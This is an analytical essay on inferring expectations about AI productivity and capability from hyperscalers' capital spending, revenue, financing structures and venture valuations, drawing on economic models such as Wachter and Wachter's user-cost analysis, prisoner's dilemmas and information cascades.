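The user cost cancels only if it stayed the same. If it had fallen from 40 to 35 cents, firms would want 22 percent more capital even with no gain in productivity, since (40/35)^1.5 is about 1.22. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, gone up.

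To apply the ratio, they need the amount of capital at both ends. The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25 percent a year, they owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Their capex from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, including the estimate for 2027. Wachter and Wachter suppose that the firms jump to their new desired capital in the first year and spend the next three replacing what wears out. With m as the multiple by which productivity rose:

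2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m)

This gives an m of 2.69 ("roughly 2.7 times" in the paper's abstract) and a capital stock of about $1.67 trillion. With the higher guidance companies had given by October 2026, m rises only to 2.72.

### What the 2.7 means

The spending data show that the firms want about 2.7 times as much capital as before. Interpreting this as a rise in productivity depends on the theory. The inferred rise applies only to the AI sector and is in economic output per unit of capital, so it doesn't translate directly into benchmark scores or time horizons.

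The spending also reflects the past more than forecasters might expect. Wachter and Wachter treat the spending of 2024 to 2027 as firms catching up with a boom that happened before 2024. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Wachter said the gain should show up in the firms' earnings by 2030. So in the model, AI has to become as profitable as the managers already think it is to justify the purchases, but it doesn't have to improve any further.

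The result is better described as a range of about 2 to 5 than as 2.7, because it depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI capital loses only 15 percent of its value a year, because buildings last for decades, the multiple falls to 2.2. If half of the $155 billion spent in 2022 had nothing to do with AI, subtracting that amount from 2022 and every later year would raise the multiple to about 4.4. The firms also did most of their buying late in the period instead of all at once in 2024. Wachter and Wachter calculate in a set of slides that this timing would imply a multiple between 3.4 and 5.0. Some of the spending may anticipate later booms, which would reduce the implied size of the one that has already happened.

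Wachter and Wachter also do the calculation for each company separately, assuming that it expects to be the only survivor in 2027. Amazon then needs a multiple of 2.0, Meta 2.5, Alphabet 3.1, Microsoft 3.6 and Oracle 6.1. These differences partly reflect where each company started, because in 2022 Amazon was already spending heavily on warehouses and Oracle was spending very little overall. But even Amazon's multiple is large, so competition for the same customers can't fully explain the result.

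These figures all describe what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter call their estimate an upper bound on the true gain if there is a collective bubble, if further scaling of AI stops working, or if firms together build too much even though each acts sensibly. They also say the estimate could be too low, because cautious managers underinvest and a firm that wants to protect a monopoly builds less than the technology would justify.

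### From productivity to economic growth

In the model, the AI sector produces 3.1 percent of US output before the boom. If its productivity rises to 2.7 times the old level and its capital grows to match, its output increases by 1.7 times its former size, which adds about 5 percent of GDP. This is the low end of Wachter and Wachter's range of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030.

For everything above 5, they also assume a 50 percent chance, in both 2028 and 2029, that another boom of the same size arrives the following year. They choose 50 percent because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty or, as Wachter put it on the call, because "nobody knows".

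| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed chance | AI productivity compared with before | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5.4 points | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19.7 points | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58.2 points | $3,192 billion |

The average weighted by these chances is about 26 points, and roughly four fifths of it comes from the two coin flips. Someone who gave each further boom a 10 percent chance would get an average of about 9 points from the same spending data. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail scenarios. This advice is sensible, but it departs from the model, in which the transformative scenario is the most likely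 of the three.

Even the 5 points rest partly on theory, because the AI sector's 3.1 percent share is derived from its capital and the production formula and has little to do with sales of AI. That share implies that the sector produced about $720 billion of output in 2022, when few people paid for AI. A smaller starting share would reduce the effect on GDP proportionally.

The last column of the table shows AI investment falling to $441 billion a year in the moderate scenario, about 60 percent below the estimate for 2027, even though the purchases paid off. Investment falls because the firms have caught up and only need to replace what wears out. A collapse in chip orders around 2029 would therefore be compatible with AI having worked as well as managers expected in 2026.

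### What the equipment has to earn

The user cost also gives a simpler test that doesn't involve booms or coin flips. At the end of 2027 the five hyperscalers would own AI capital worth about $1.67 trillion. This is consistent with their purchases since 2024, which would still be worth roughly $1.7 trillion if equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year and firms buy it evenly through each year. The capital has to earn 15 percent a year for its owners and another 25 percent to make up for depreciation, for a total of 40 percent, or about $668 billion a year.

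That sum is what must remain after running costs, so revenue has to be higher. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) states the same condition in terms of revenue and adds the costs of power, cooling, networking, labor and maintenance.

Customers will pay for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. Value capture is the share of a technology's total benefit that its makers or financiers keep. If the vendors keep a third after running costs, AI must create about $2 trillion of benefit a year, leaving users with about $1.3 trillion. The next table varies the assumptions and uses Wachter and Wachter's formula to calculate how much capital the firms would own at each depreciation rate.

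| Yearly depreciation | Required return | Capital at end of 2027 | Needed per year | Total benefit if vendors keep a third | Total benefit if vendors keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | $2.30 trillion | $689 billion | $2.1 trillion | $6.9 trillion |
| 25% | 15% | $1.67 trillion | $668 billion | $2.0 trillion | $6.7 trillion |
| 33% | 15% | $1.38 trillion | $668 billion | $2.0 trillion | $6.7 trillion |
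| 25% | 10% | $1.67 trillion | $584 billion | $1.8 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
| 25% | 25% | $1.67 trillion | $835 billion | $2.5 trillion | $8.3 trillion |

The depreciation rate, which investors often argue about, hardly changes the yearly sum, because equipment that wears out faster costs more to hold but leaves less in 2027 to earn a return on. If the equipment has a shorter life, though, buyers have to earn the money sooner.

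The share that vendors keep matters far more, and past innovations suggest it will be low. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They started with about 7 percent and lost a fifth of their advantage each year as competitors imitated them. To pay for the hyperscalers' equipment, AI would have to create $9.5 trillion of benefit a year if vendors kept 7 percent, or about $30 trillion, nearly the whole annual output of the United States, if they kept 2.2 percent.

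No finance department can be planning on that, so the hyperscalers must expect to keep much more than innovators usually do. They have reason to, because Nordhaus's average covers ideas, which competitors can copy, while a cloud company rents out machines. A customer who copies an AI model still needs chips to run it. Competition between cloud companies can push rents down, but not below the user cost for long, because firms would then stop replacing their chips. The danger for the hyperscalers is that rents could stay below that cost until firms do so.

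These sums are hard to reconcile with the best-known low estimate of AI's effects. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labor and capital) by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He based this on how many tasks AI could profitably take over and how much it would save on each. A gain of that size is worth about $220 billion a year in the United States and, if the whole world had the same gain, about $730 billion a year worldwide. The five companies would have to keep more than nine tenths of the worldwide benefit to cover their costs.

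The conflict is smaller for GDP, whose growth includes the effect of added capital. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put Acemoglu's forecast of AI's boost to US GDP at less than 2 percent over ten years. Two percent of world output would be about $2.1 trillion, close to the $2 trillion in the table. But that gain would arrive in the mid-2030s, when most of the chips that firms buy by 2027 will be worn out or obsolete. So the hyperscalers' spending conflicts with Acemoglu's forecast mainly over how soon the gain arrives. His estimate also describes the AI of early 2024, before models could complete software tasks that take people many hours, and updating it with his method would probably give a higher figure today.

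### What AI earns now

OpenAI's annualized revenue, the best-known revenue figure in the industry, stopped growing in autumn 2026. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent lower than the company had expected, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

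Annualized revenue is income from a short period scaled up to a full year. No accounting standard defines it, and the period may be a quarter, a month or a day. Landymore writes that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of yearly usage based on recent data. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

Investors also learned in October that they had been comparing revenue figures calculated in different ways. Press reports in September had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, documents for the company's backers gave close to $50 billion. The higher figure counted the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic does, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). If a customer pays a cloud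 company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company passes on $30, OpenAI's revenue is $100 by this method and $30 by the other. The larger figure is better for measuring what users think AI is worth, but the smaller one is safer for adding up several companies' revenue, because the cloud company may also count the same sale.

Few other companies publish an AI figure. Microsoft put the annual run rate of its AI business at $37 billion in March 2026, up 123 percent in a year. At that pace it would be a little over $60 billion by the end of November. Anthropic's compute spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter comes to about $40 billion a year, most of which presumably goes to cloud companies. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion to $70 billion brings the total to between $150 billion and $170 billion. This total counts some money twice, because OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft,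 but it also omits a lot, including the other AI customers of Amazon and Google and whatever AI adds to advertising at Google and Meta.

Even so, this revenue is only about a quarter of the $668 billion, and companies still have to pay running costs out of it. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets today's revenue against equipment that companies will finish buying in December 2027. The equipment they have bought since 2024 will be worth about $1 trillion at the end of 2026 and needs to earn about $410 billion a year, though part of it is still under construction. On this rough count, revenue would have to double in each of the next two years to reach $668 billion by the end of 2028. Microsoft's AI business was growing that fast in March, and so was OpenAI until September.

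The hyperscalers can rely on contracts, which are firmer than a growth rate. Early in 2026 Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted business it had yet to deliver, Oracle $553 billion and Google's cloud division $460 billion. Not all of this is for AI. Oracle has told investors to expect its cloud infrastructure revenue to rise from $18 billion in its 2026 financial year to $144 billion in 2030. A company with such contracts can justify a new data center without any view on how capable AI will become.

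But someone has to hold that view, because the contracts depend on customers being able to pay. Amazon's estimated spending for 2027 rests partly on large commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, almost as much as its annualized revenue. When OpenAI pays for compute with investors' money, the cloud company books it as revenue, even though no user has yet found AI worth that much. Some of the hyperscalers' apparent optimism is therefore that of their customers or their customers' backers. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can keep paying for a while even if its revenue stays flat.

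### From expected revenue to expected capability

Suppose the hyperscalers really do expect the revenue. Would AI need to become much more capable to bring it in?

Potlogea and Ho put labor compensation worldwide at around $50 trillion a year. If vendors keep a third of the benefit from AI, it would take $2 trillion of benefit a year to pay for the equipment, or 4 percent of that compensation. An average worker with a forty-hour week would have to save a little over an hour and a half each week. If only a quarter of workers, measured by pay, used AI, each would need to save about six and a half hours. For programmers and other office workers, this might well be possible with the models of late 2026 if their employers learned to use them. That would be a very large change in a few years, but in adoption rather than capability. The same revenue could also come from a smaller number of tasks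 that only better models can do, and nothing in the spending data distinguishes these two possibilities.

Rental prices support the more modest reading. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $3 million, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that at current on-demand prices an AI data center earns back its cost in about one year. A firm needs little confidence in long-term demand at those prices, since it could lose every customer after eighteen months and still make a profit. However, on-demand prices overstate the likely return because they apply to short rentals during a shortage. Customers who sign for years usually pay less, and prices would fall if capacity grew faster than demand. The payback estimate is therefore strong evidence that the next data center is worth building, but much weaker evidence that the thousandth would be.

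The investor David Cahn takes the opposite view in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. Cahn argues that only artificial general intelligence could justify the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade, and names Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave as the ones betting on it. Microsoft and Amazon, Cahn says, were pursuing wider adoption instead. Cahn was referring to talk of data centers drawing 100 or even 250 gigawatts. Estimates of the cost per gigawatt range from about $10 billion to $40 billion. At the top of that range, 250 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion and have to earn $4 trillion a year. If AI companies kept a third of the benefit their products created, that benefit would have to be $12 trillion a year, or 24 percent of the world's wages, which saving people a few hours a week would hardly provide.

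A forecaster can learn more from the spending a company has committed to than from the ambition of its announcements. Purchases up to 2027 are consistent with broad use of today's AI. Most of the proposals that would require something like general intelligence have not become commitments. Cahn thought in 2025 that progress in new models had tapered off. The time horizons METR has measured since then contradict this, but they don't affect the arithmetic.

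Highly capable AI could also bring its vendors too little revenue. If an AI created $10 trillion of benefit a year, five times the amount required in the table, but a dozen companies offered nearly identical versions, competition might leave the vendors with 3 percent. They would keep $300 billion, less than half of what the equipment must earn. Investors in fiber-optic cable were right about the internet but still lost their money. A firm that foresaw a powerful but easily copied technology might therefore invest very little, and an outsider would mistake its restraint for doubt about the technology.

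OpenAI's autumn is a mild example of this. Forlini attributes the company's flat revenue partly to a poor reception for its new model, GPT-6.2, and also describes strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. When business customers choose a rival's model, OpenAI loses revenue, but AI does not become less capable. A forecaster who used OpenAI's sales to gauge progress would have concluded that progress had stopped, even though METR found in the same months that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

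### What firms would spend if they expected full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts with the belief that AI will eventually be able to do every task and calculates how much the world should then invest, rather than inferring beliefs from spending. Investment buys compute and better algorithms. More compute for training lets AI automate more tasks, and the rest of the compute runs "digital workers" that do them. Their output raises economic growth, and part of that output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

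Potlogea and Ho report that in their model, the best level of investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The five hyperscalers spent $381 billion that year, one sixty-sixth as much. The $1.09 trillion estimated for 2027 is about 1 percent of world output. The model's figure is so high because the yearly payoff is most of the world's $50 trillion in wages, so every year of delay is costly.

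By this standard the hyperscalers look cautious. If they were sure that enough compute would soon automate all work, they should be trying to spend many times more than they do. Potlogea and Ho also modeled investors who saw a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and who lost most of the benefit of their AI research to others. Investment in the model fell to about 15 percent of world output, which is still more than is actually being spent. Losing the research benefits made almost no difference on its own.

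Potlogea and Ho conclude instead that the world may be investing too little. They list other possible reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation or special taxes, uncertainty about what robots will cost, and conformism. They also admit that investors may see a flaw in the model. One visible fault is that, with its standard settings, it forecasts economic growth of 23 percent for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, calls its assumptions about adjustment costs (the expense of building up quickly) controversial.

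Those costs matter most when inferring what the hyperscalers expect. No company could have spent trillions of dollars on AI chips in 2025, because factories to make them take years to build. The planner also considers the benefit to everyone, while Amazon considers its own revenue and has to persuade lenders. The gap is therefore some evidence that the firms aren't certain of full automation, but it can't show how likely they think it is. A company convinced that AI will do all work by 2030 faces the same limited supply of chips as one that merely expects good cloud sales, so for now their capital spending might look much the same.

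## Reasons to spend that carry no news about the technology

Forecasters who use hyperscalers' spending to estimate how much those companies expect AI to earn are assuming that these expectations drive the spending. But companies may also build because a rival is building, because they trust other investors' judgment more than their own, or because someone else carries part of the risk. Investment can then grow without anyone having learned anything new about AI.

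### Racing a rival

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to build $100 billion of data centers. If AI disappoints, the data centers are worthless. If AI transforms the industry, a company that builds alone gains $600 billion, with $500 billion coming from business it takes from the other company and $100 billion from new business. If both build, neither takes business from the other and each gains $150 billion. These gains are before the cost of building. Both companies put the chance of a transformation at 20 percent. The table gives the average results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

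| | B builds | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −70, −70 | +20, −100 |
| A waits | −100, +20 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A loses $70 billion by building and $100 billion by waiting. If B waits, A gains $20 billion by building and nothing by waiting. A should therefore build regardless of what B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both build, and on average each ends up $70 billion worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

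An observer who knew these payoffs would learn little from the construction. Each company builds, whatever its rival does, once it puts the chance of a transformation above one in six. A single owner of both companies would build only above two in three. A's spending therefore shows that it doesn't put the chance at 5 percent, but A would spend the same at 20 percent as at 60, so the likelihood ratio between those two beliefs is 1. The result depends on how much existing business is at risk. If a company building alone could take only $100 billion from the other, it would need to put the chance above 50 percent before building regardless of what its rival did.

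Executives have described their choice in similar terms. In July 2024 a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet whether hyperscalers might have too much capacity by 2025. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 earnings transcript*, 2024). He added that Alphabet could use any spare equipment elsewhere in the business. The analyst also asked whether a shortage of training data would soon stop models from improving. Pichai left that open and said other optimizations would keep making models better either way. His case for spending didn't depend on whether larger training runs would keep improving models, which is what a capability forecaster would most like to know.

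Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). He argued that a company that planned for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it became possible in three. He also called a collapse like those after earlier infrastructure booms "definitely a possibility".

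A month later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. He said Meta was building early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its existing business and, at worst, slow construction for a while.

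Zuckerberg gave no probability for the optimistic cases, and his argument doesn't depend on their being likely. The argument is also convenient for anyone defending a large budget to shareholders, so his statements don't prove that fear of rivals is the main motive. But they make it hard to treat Meta's capex as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because by his own account the spending reflects the early end of a wide range of possible dates.

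### Copying other investors

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Abhijit Banerjee, 1992) show how sensible people can ignore what they know and copy earlier choices instead. An information cascade is a run of people doing this.

In a simple example, ten investors decide one after another whether to put money into AI, which starts with even odds of paying off. Each has done private research that gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see what earlier investors did but not what their research found, and anyone who finds the odds exactly even follows their own research. The next table assumes that everyone so far has invested.

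| Investor | Odds of success if own research is unfavorable | Odds if it is favorable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | Follows own research |
| 2nd | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Follows own research |
| 3rd | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | Invests either way |
| 10th | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | Invests either way |

The first two investments reveal two favorable findings. Each doubles the odds that AI will pay off, because favorable research is twice as likely if it will (2/3 divided by 1/3). The third investor therefore starts from odds of 4 to 1. Unfavorable research would only halve them to 2 to 1, so the third invests regardless, and the fourth learns nothing from that investment. Everyone after that faces the same odds and makes the same choice. After ten investments the odds are still 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance. If all ten investors had published favorable research, the odds would be 1,024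 to 1.

In a long enough line of such investors, the herd settles on the wrong choice one time in five. It can also break up quickly, because it rests on two people's research. An investor whose research is right nine times in ten, and points against AI, would put the odds at 4 to 9 in favor and decline to invest. If others knew how good that research was, many would follow. Forecasters may therefore learn as little about AI from investors' sudden retreat as from their arrival.

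The model only partly fits hyperscalers. They decide every quarter how much to spend, and an amount reveals more than a yes or no. They also see whether customers turn up, which can end a mistaken cascade. The model fits much better for outsiders who lend because of the hyperscalers' decisions. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) reports that analysts at S&P Global Ratings typically see confidential information about the companies they rate, yet they wrote that the six largest hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on AI. S&P therefore assumes that the investment will work out, though it limits how much debt a company can take on before its rating falls. A pension fund that buys Alphabet's bonds because of S&P's rating relies on S&P, which relies on Alphabet, so the purchase adds nothing to what Alphabet's capex already revealed.

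Managers may follow others even when they think the others are wrong. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), assume that capable managers tend to receive similar information and therefore to make the same mistakes, while incapable managers make theirs at random. Employers who can't observe ability directly will then judge a manager who failed alone more harshly than one who failed along with everybody else, so a manager who cares about the next job has reason to make the same investments as others.

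This probably matters more for fund managers and hired executives than for Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through its share structure, as Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out. Share buyers have another reason to join. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites research on skilled traders who recognize a bubble but stay in it, hoping to sell before it ends.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

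Nvidia helps finance data centers for companies that buy its chips. The news site The Information tallied Nvidia's disclosures up to its July 2026 quarter, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. By that count, Nvidia had given as much as $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, and had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI cloud companies. Under some of the guarantees, Nvidia must pay the landlord if a tenant defaults. It has also promised to buy computing capacity. Nvidia's investments cover the part of a project that lenders usually won't finance, and its guarantees make it easier to borrow the rest.

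*Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) counts at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023. Through these deals, Nvidia acquired a 10 percent stake in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out.

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a cloud company, which borrows another $4 billion and spends all $5 billion on Nvidia's chips. If the chips cost $1.5 billion to make, Nvidia makes $2.5 billion even if its stake becomes worthless, so it doesn't need high hopes for AI to agree to the deal. If Nvidia also guarantees the loan, it would lose $1.5 billion in a complete failure. Guarantees on the scale of Nvidia's are therefore evidence of real confidence, but only Nvidia's. A forecaster who also treats the cloud company's capex and the lender's loan as independent evidence of confidence in AI is counting Nvidia's confidence three times.

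Nvidia's support could also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. In November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had "a lot of work" to do to understand whether these were the right types of investments. If Nvidia became stricter about investing, some customers would buy fewer chips even though AI had not changed.

One promise can appear in several companies' figures. When OpenAI agrees to rent computing power from Oracle, Oracle counts the contract as future business. Oracle then leases a building and orders chips, so the landlord and the chip supplier can report new business too. A bank lends to the landlord because of the lease. All these figures depend on OpenAI's forecast of its own revenue. Monitor Daily's *AI Spending Balloons Despite Bubble Concerns* reports S&P's warning that such links between OpenAI, Nvidia, CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle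 could create artificial demand.

FactSet (2026), a financial data company, reports that Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years that start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years. Together, the leases are worth almost three times the capex Oracle plans for 2027. FactSet attributes Oracle's growing debt to contracts to build capacity for OpenAI.

### Borrowed money

Hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all their capex from their own cash. FactSet finds that new debt rose from 9 percent of the five companies' capex in the 2024 financial year to 32 percent in the twelve months to mid-2026. They borrowed $115 billion directly in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to Fi-Desk's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). In June Alphabet raised $84.75 billion by selling new shares, although almost half was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards.

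S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow for all six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, in 2026 and 2027. S&P expects no recovery until 2029, and it generally assumes in its models that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will slow in 2028. A month earlier, FactSet had expected Alphabet and Microsoft to have positive free cash flow in their 2026 financial years. S&P's predicted recovery depends on its assumptions about revenue and capex, so a forecaster can't use it as evidence that AI will pay off.

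Most hyperscalers can repay their lenders from other income. In the third quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $50.1 billion of Meta's $51.2 billion of revenue. According to FactSet, four of the five companies each have total debt of at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. AI helps Meta choose which ads to show, but Meta can repay its debt without developing superintelligence.

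Oracle is the exception, because its lenders do have to think about AI, or at least about whether OpenAI will pay its bills. In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB, in the lowest investment-grade category. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026) reports that S&P had expected capex of $60 billion for the year to May 2027, about a third less than Oracle planned. S&P attributed most of the gap to component prices and new contracts. It now expects Oracle to spend nearly $42 billion more that year than its operations bring in.

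Outsiders often can't tell who carries the risk. A hyperscaler may rent a data center and give the landlord a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. Companies don't have to record these guarantees in their accounts unless payment is "probable", according to IFR, a news service for the bond market. Mark Habib of S&P said in October 2026 that hyperscalers also back smaller AI companies in ways that may not appear in their disclosures (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026). S&P has no estimate of how much debt this involves. A loan to an unknown data center developer can therefore look like a bold bet on AI when the lender is relying on a hyperscaler's promise to pay.

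### Why rivalry doesn't empty the signal

Sarma and colleagues have a point when they call capital investment "informed bets", because even companies in a race have relevant information. In the two-company example, both wait if they put the chance of a transformation at 10 percent, so the fact that they are racing is evidence that they think a transformation is plausible. Companies also learn from their customers. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in a year, and credited strong demand for AI. When Microsoft responds to Google's expansion, it is responding to a company that knows the market well.

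Overbuilding also costs more than Pichai implied in 2024. FactSet expects servers, chips and other computing equipment, which age quickly, to make up about 60 percent of hyperscalers' data-center capex in 2026, up from 43 percent in 2022. At a user cost of 40 cents per dollar a year, a company that finishes $100 billion of data centers two years too early loses about $70 billion if they stand idle. It loses $40 billion in the first year and $30 billion in the second, when the data centers are worth only $75 billion. Meta can reduce the loss by using spare chips for advertising, but probably not by much if most of its chips are spare.

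The more a company must spend to keep up with its rivals, the better its spending is as evidence of confidence. Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026 is almost four times what it spent in 2024. In the two-company example, where building cost $100 billion, a company would build regardless of what its rival did only if it put the chance of a transformation above 17 percent. If building cost $380 billion and nothing else changed, that threshold would be 63 percent. But the stakes have probably grown too, because more of Google's business now depends on AI. If they had grown by the same factor as the cost, the threshold would still be 17 percent. The rise in spending since 2024 is therefore some evidence of greater confidence, but nobody outside these companies can say how much.

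### Telling belief from rivalry

The most direct evidence of which motive dominates would be chip utilization, the share of time that chips are doing useful work, because a company that builds mainly to keep up with a rival will accept idle chips. Hyperscalers rarely publish it. FactSet relays reports from July 2026 that Meta was planning a cloud business to sell spare AI compute, and infers that Meta's own AI work wasn't using all the capacity it was building. Zuckerberg's strategy of building early would produce such a surplus. Capacity was still scarce elsewhere. S&P Global describes demand for AI as robust but limited by supply, and Meta probably wouldn't have considered renting out chips if nobody wanted them.

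Rental prices are easier to observe. If competition has led companies to build too much, chip rents should fall, most of all for older chips. FactSet found in July 2026 that contract rents and second-hand prices were holding up well even for Nvidia's A100 and H100, which came out three to six years earlier. That is good evidence against overbuilding up to that date, but weaker evidence about 2028, because FactSet attributes the high prices partly to today's shortage, and customers may be paying rent with investors' money. If rents fell for several quarters while hyperscalers kept raising their orders, rivalry would become the more likely explanation for the orders. If rents and orders fell together, that would suggest the shortage had ended.

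It also matters who would lose money if demand disappeared. A company that buys chips with its own cash and no guarantee bears the loss if its judgment is wrong. When a supplier or a hyperscaler covers the losses, the forecaster should look at the guarantor's reasons and give the borrower's little weight. Who bears the losses is at least partly public, though Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), warns that the reported figures "do not tell the entire story".

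Contract length indicates how far ahead a buyer is confident of its needs. A customer who can leave after a few months is only paying for what AI does now. A customer with enough income of its own who signs for five years of computing power, with no way out, must expect to need it in year five. A building lease of the same length is weaker evidence, because the tenant can replace the chips or use the space for something else. According to FactSet, SpaceX has been renting data center capacity to AI developers on terms that include short exit clauses. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in October 2025 that the company was preparing sites so it could add capacity quickly if needed, and forming partnerships that gave it "option value for future compute needs". A company certain of its future demand would have less reason to pay for the option to wait.

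## What a venture funding round reveals about odds of success

Venture investors can rationally back a company that they expect to fail, so their money is weaker evidence of what informed people believe about AI than their risk of loss suggests. A fund that buys shares in a young company usually has no guarantor and loses its whole stake if the company fails.

### Why investors back likely failures

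Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups. Ten return nothing, eight return a total of $90 million, and two return $255 million each. The fund has tripled its $200 million, and 85 percent of the proceeds came from those two companies. The other 18 returned only half of the $180 million invested in them.

Real portfolios look much like this. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites research by Hall and Woodward in which about half of venture-backed startups ended up worth nothing, and research by Sahlman in which a tenth of investments produced 85 percent of returns. It also gives the example of Google, in which the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in 1999 and sold its stake for $4 billion in 2005, 320 times as much. With a return that large, a one in 320 chance of success would have been enough to break even on average.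 If Sequoia required a return of 25 percent a year, it needed a chance of just over 1 percent. Bessemer Ventures, another well-known firm, could have invested in Google too, but one of its partners didn't want to meet the founders.

A fund's decision to back an AI lab shows that the fund puts the lab's chance of success above some threshold, which may be very low. A forecaster who already gives the lab a 20 percent chance has no reason to raise that estimate on hearing that someone invested.

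### Chance and payoff in one price

Forecasters can't work out the probability of success from a valuation alone, because the valuation reflects that probability multiplied by what success would be worth. A $30 billion valuation is equally consistent with a 1 percent chance of $3 trillion and a 10 percent chance of $300 billion.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no sales, so its valuation depends almost entirely on what investors expect it to achieve. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a superintelligence that doesn't endanger people. According to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese news report, investors valued SSI at about $5 billion that September, when it had ten employees, and at $32 billion in April 2025. The table shows the chance of success that would justify the $32 billion valuation, assuming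 SSI would be worth nothing if it failed and issues no more shares.

| Value of SSI if it succeeds | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for 25% a year over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 32% | 98% |
| $300 billion | 11% | 33% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 10% |
| $3 trillion | 1% | 3% |

A forecaster who can set an upper limit on the payoff can work out the minimum probability of success that investors assumed. If no investor imagined SSI being worth more than $3 trillion, they must have given it at least a 1 percent chance of success. That minimum is informative, but it wouldn't change many forecasts.

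Rising valuations are just as ambiguous. Flapping Airplanes, a research lab founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Its investors may think its research is four times as likely to work, or that the same success would earn four times as much. An event such as Anthropic's stock-market listing can change the second estimate without any new result from the lab.

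The payoff is also in dollars, so a technical advance that rivals copy within months can still leave the lab's investors with a loss.

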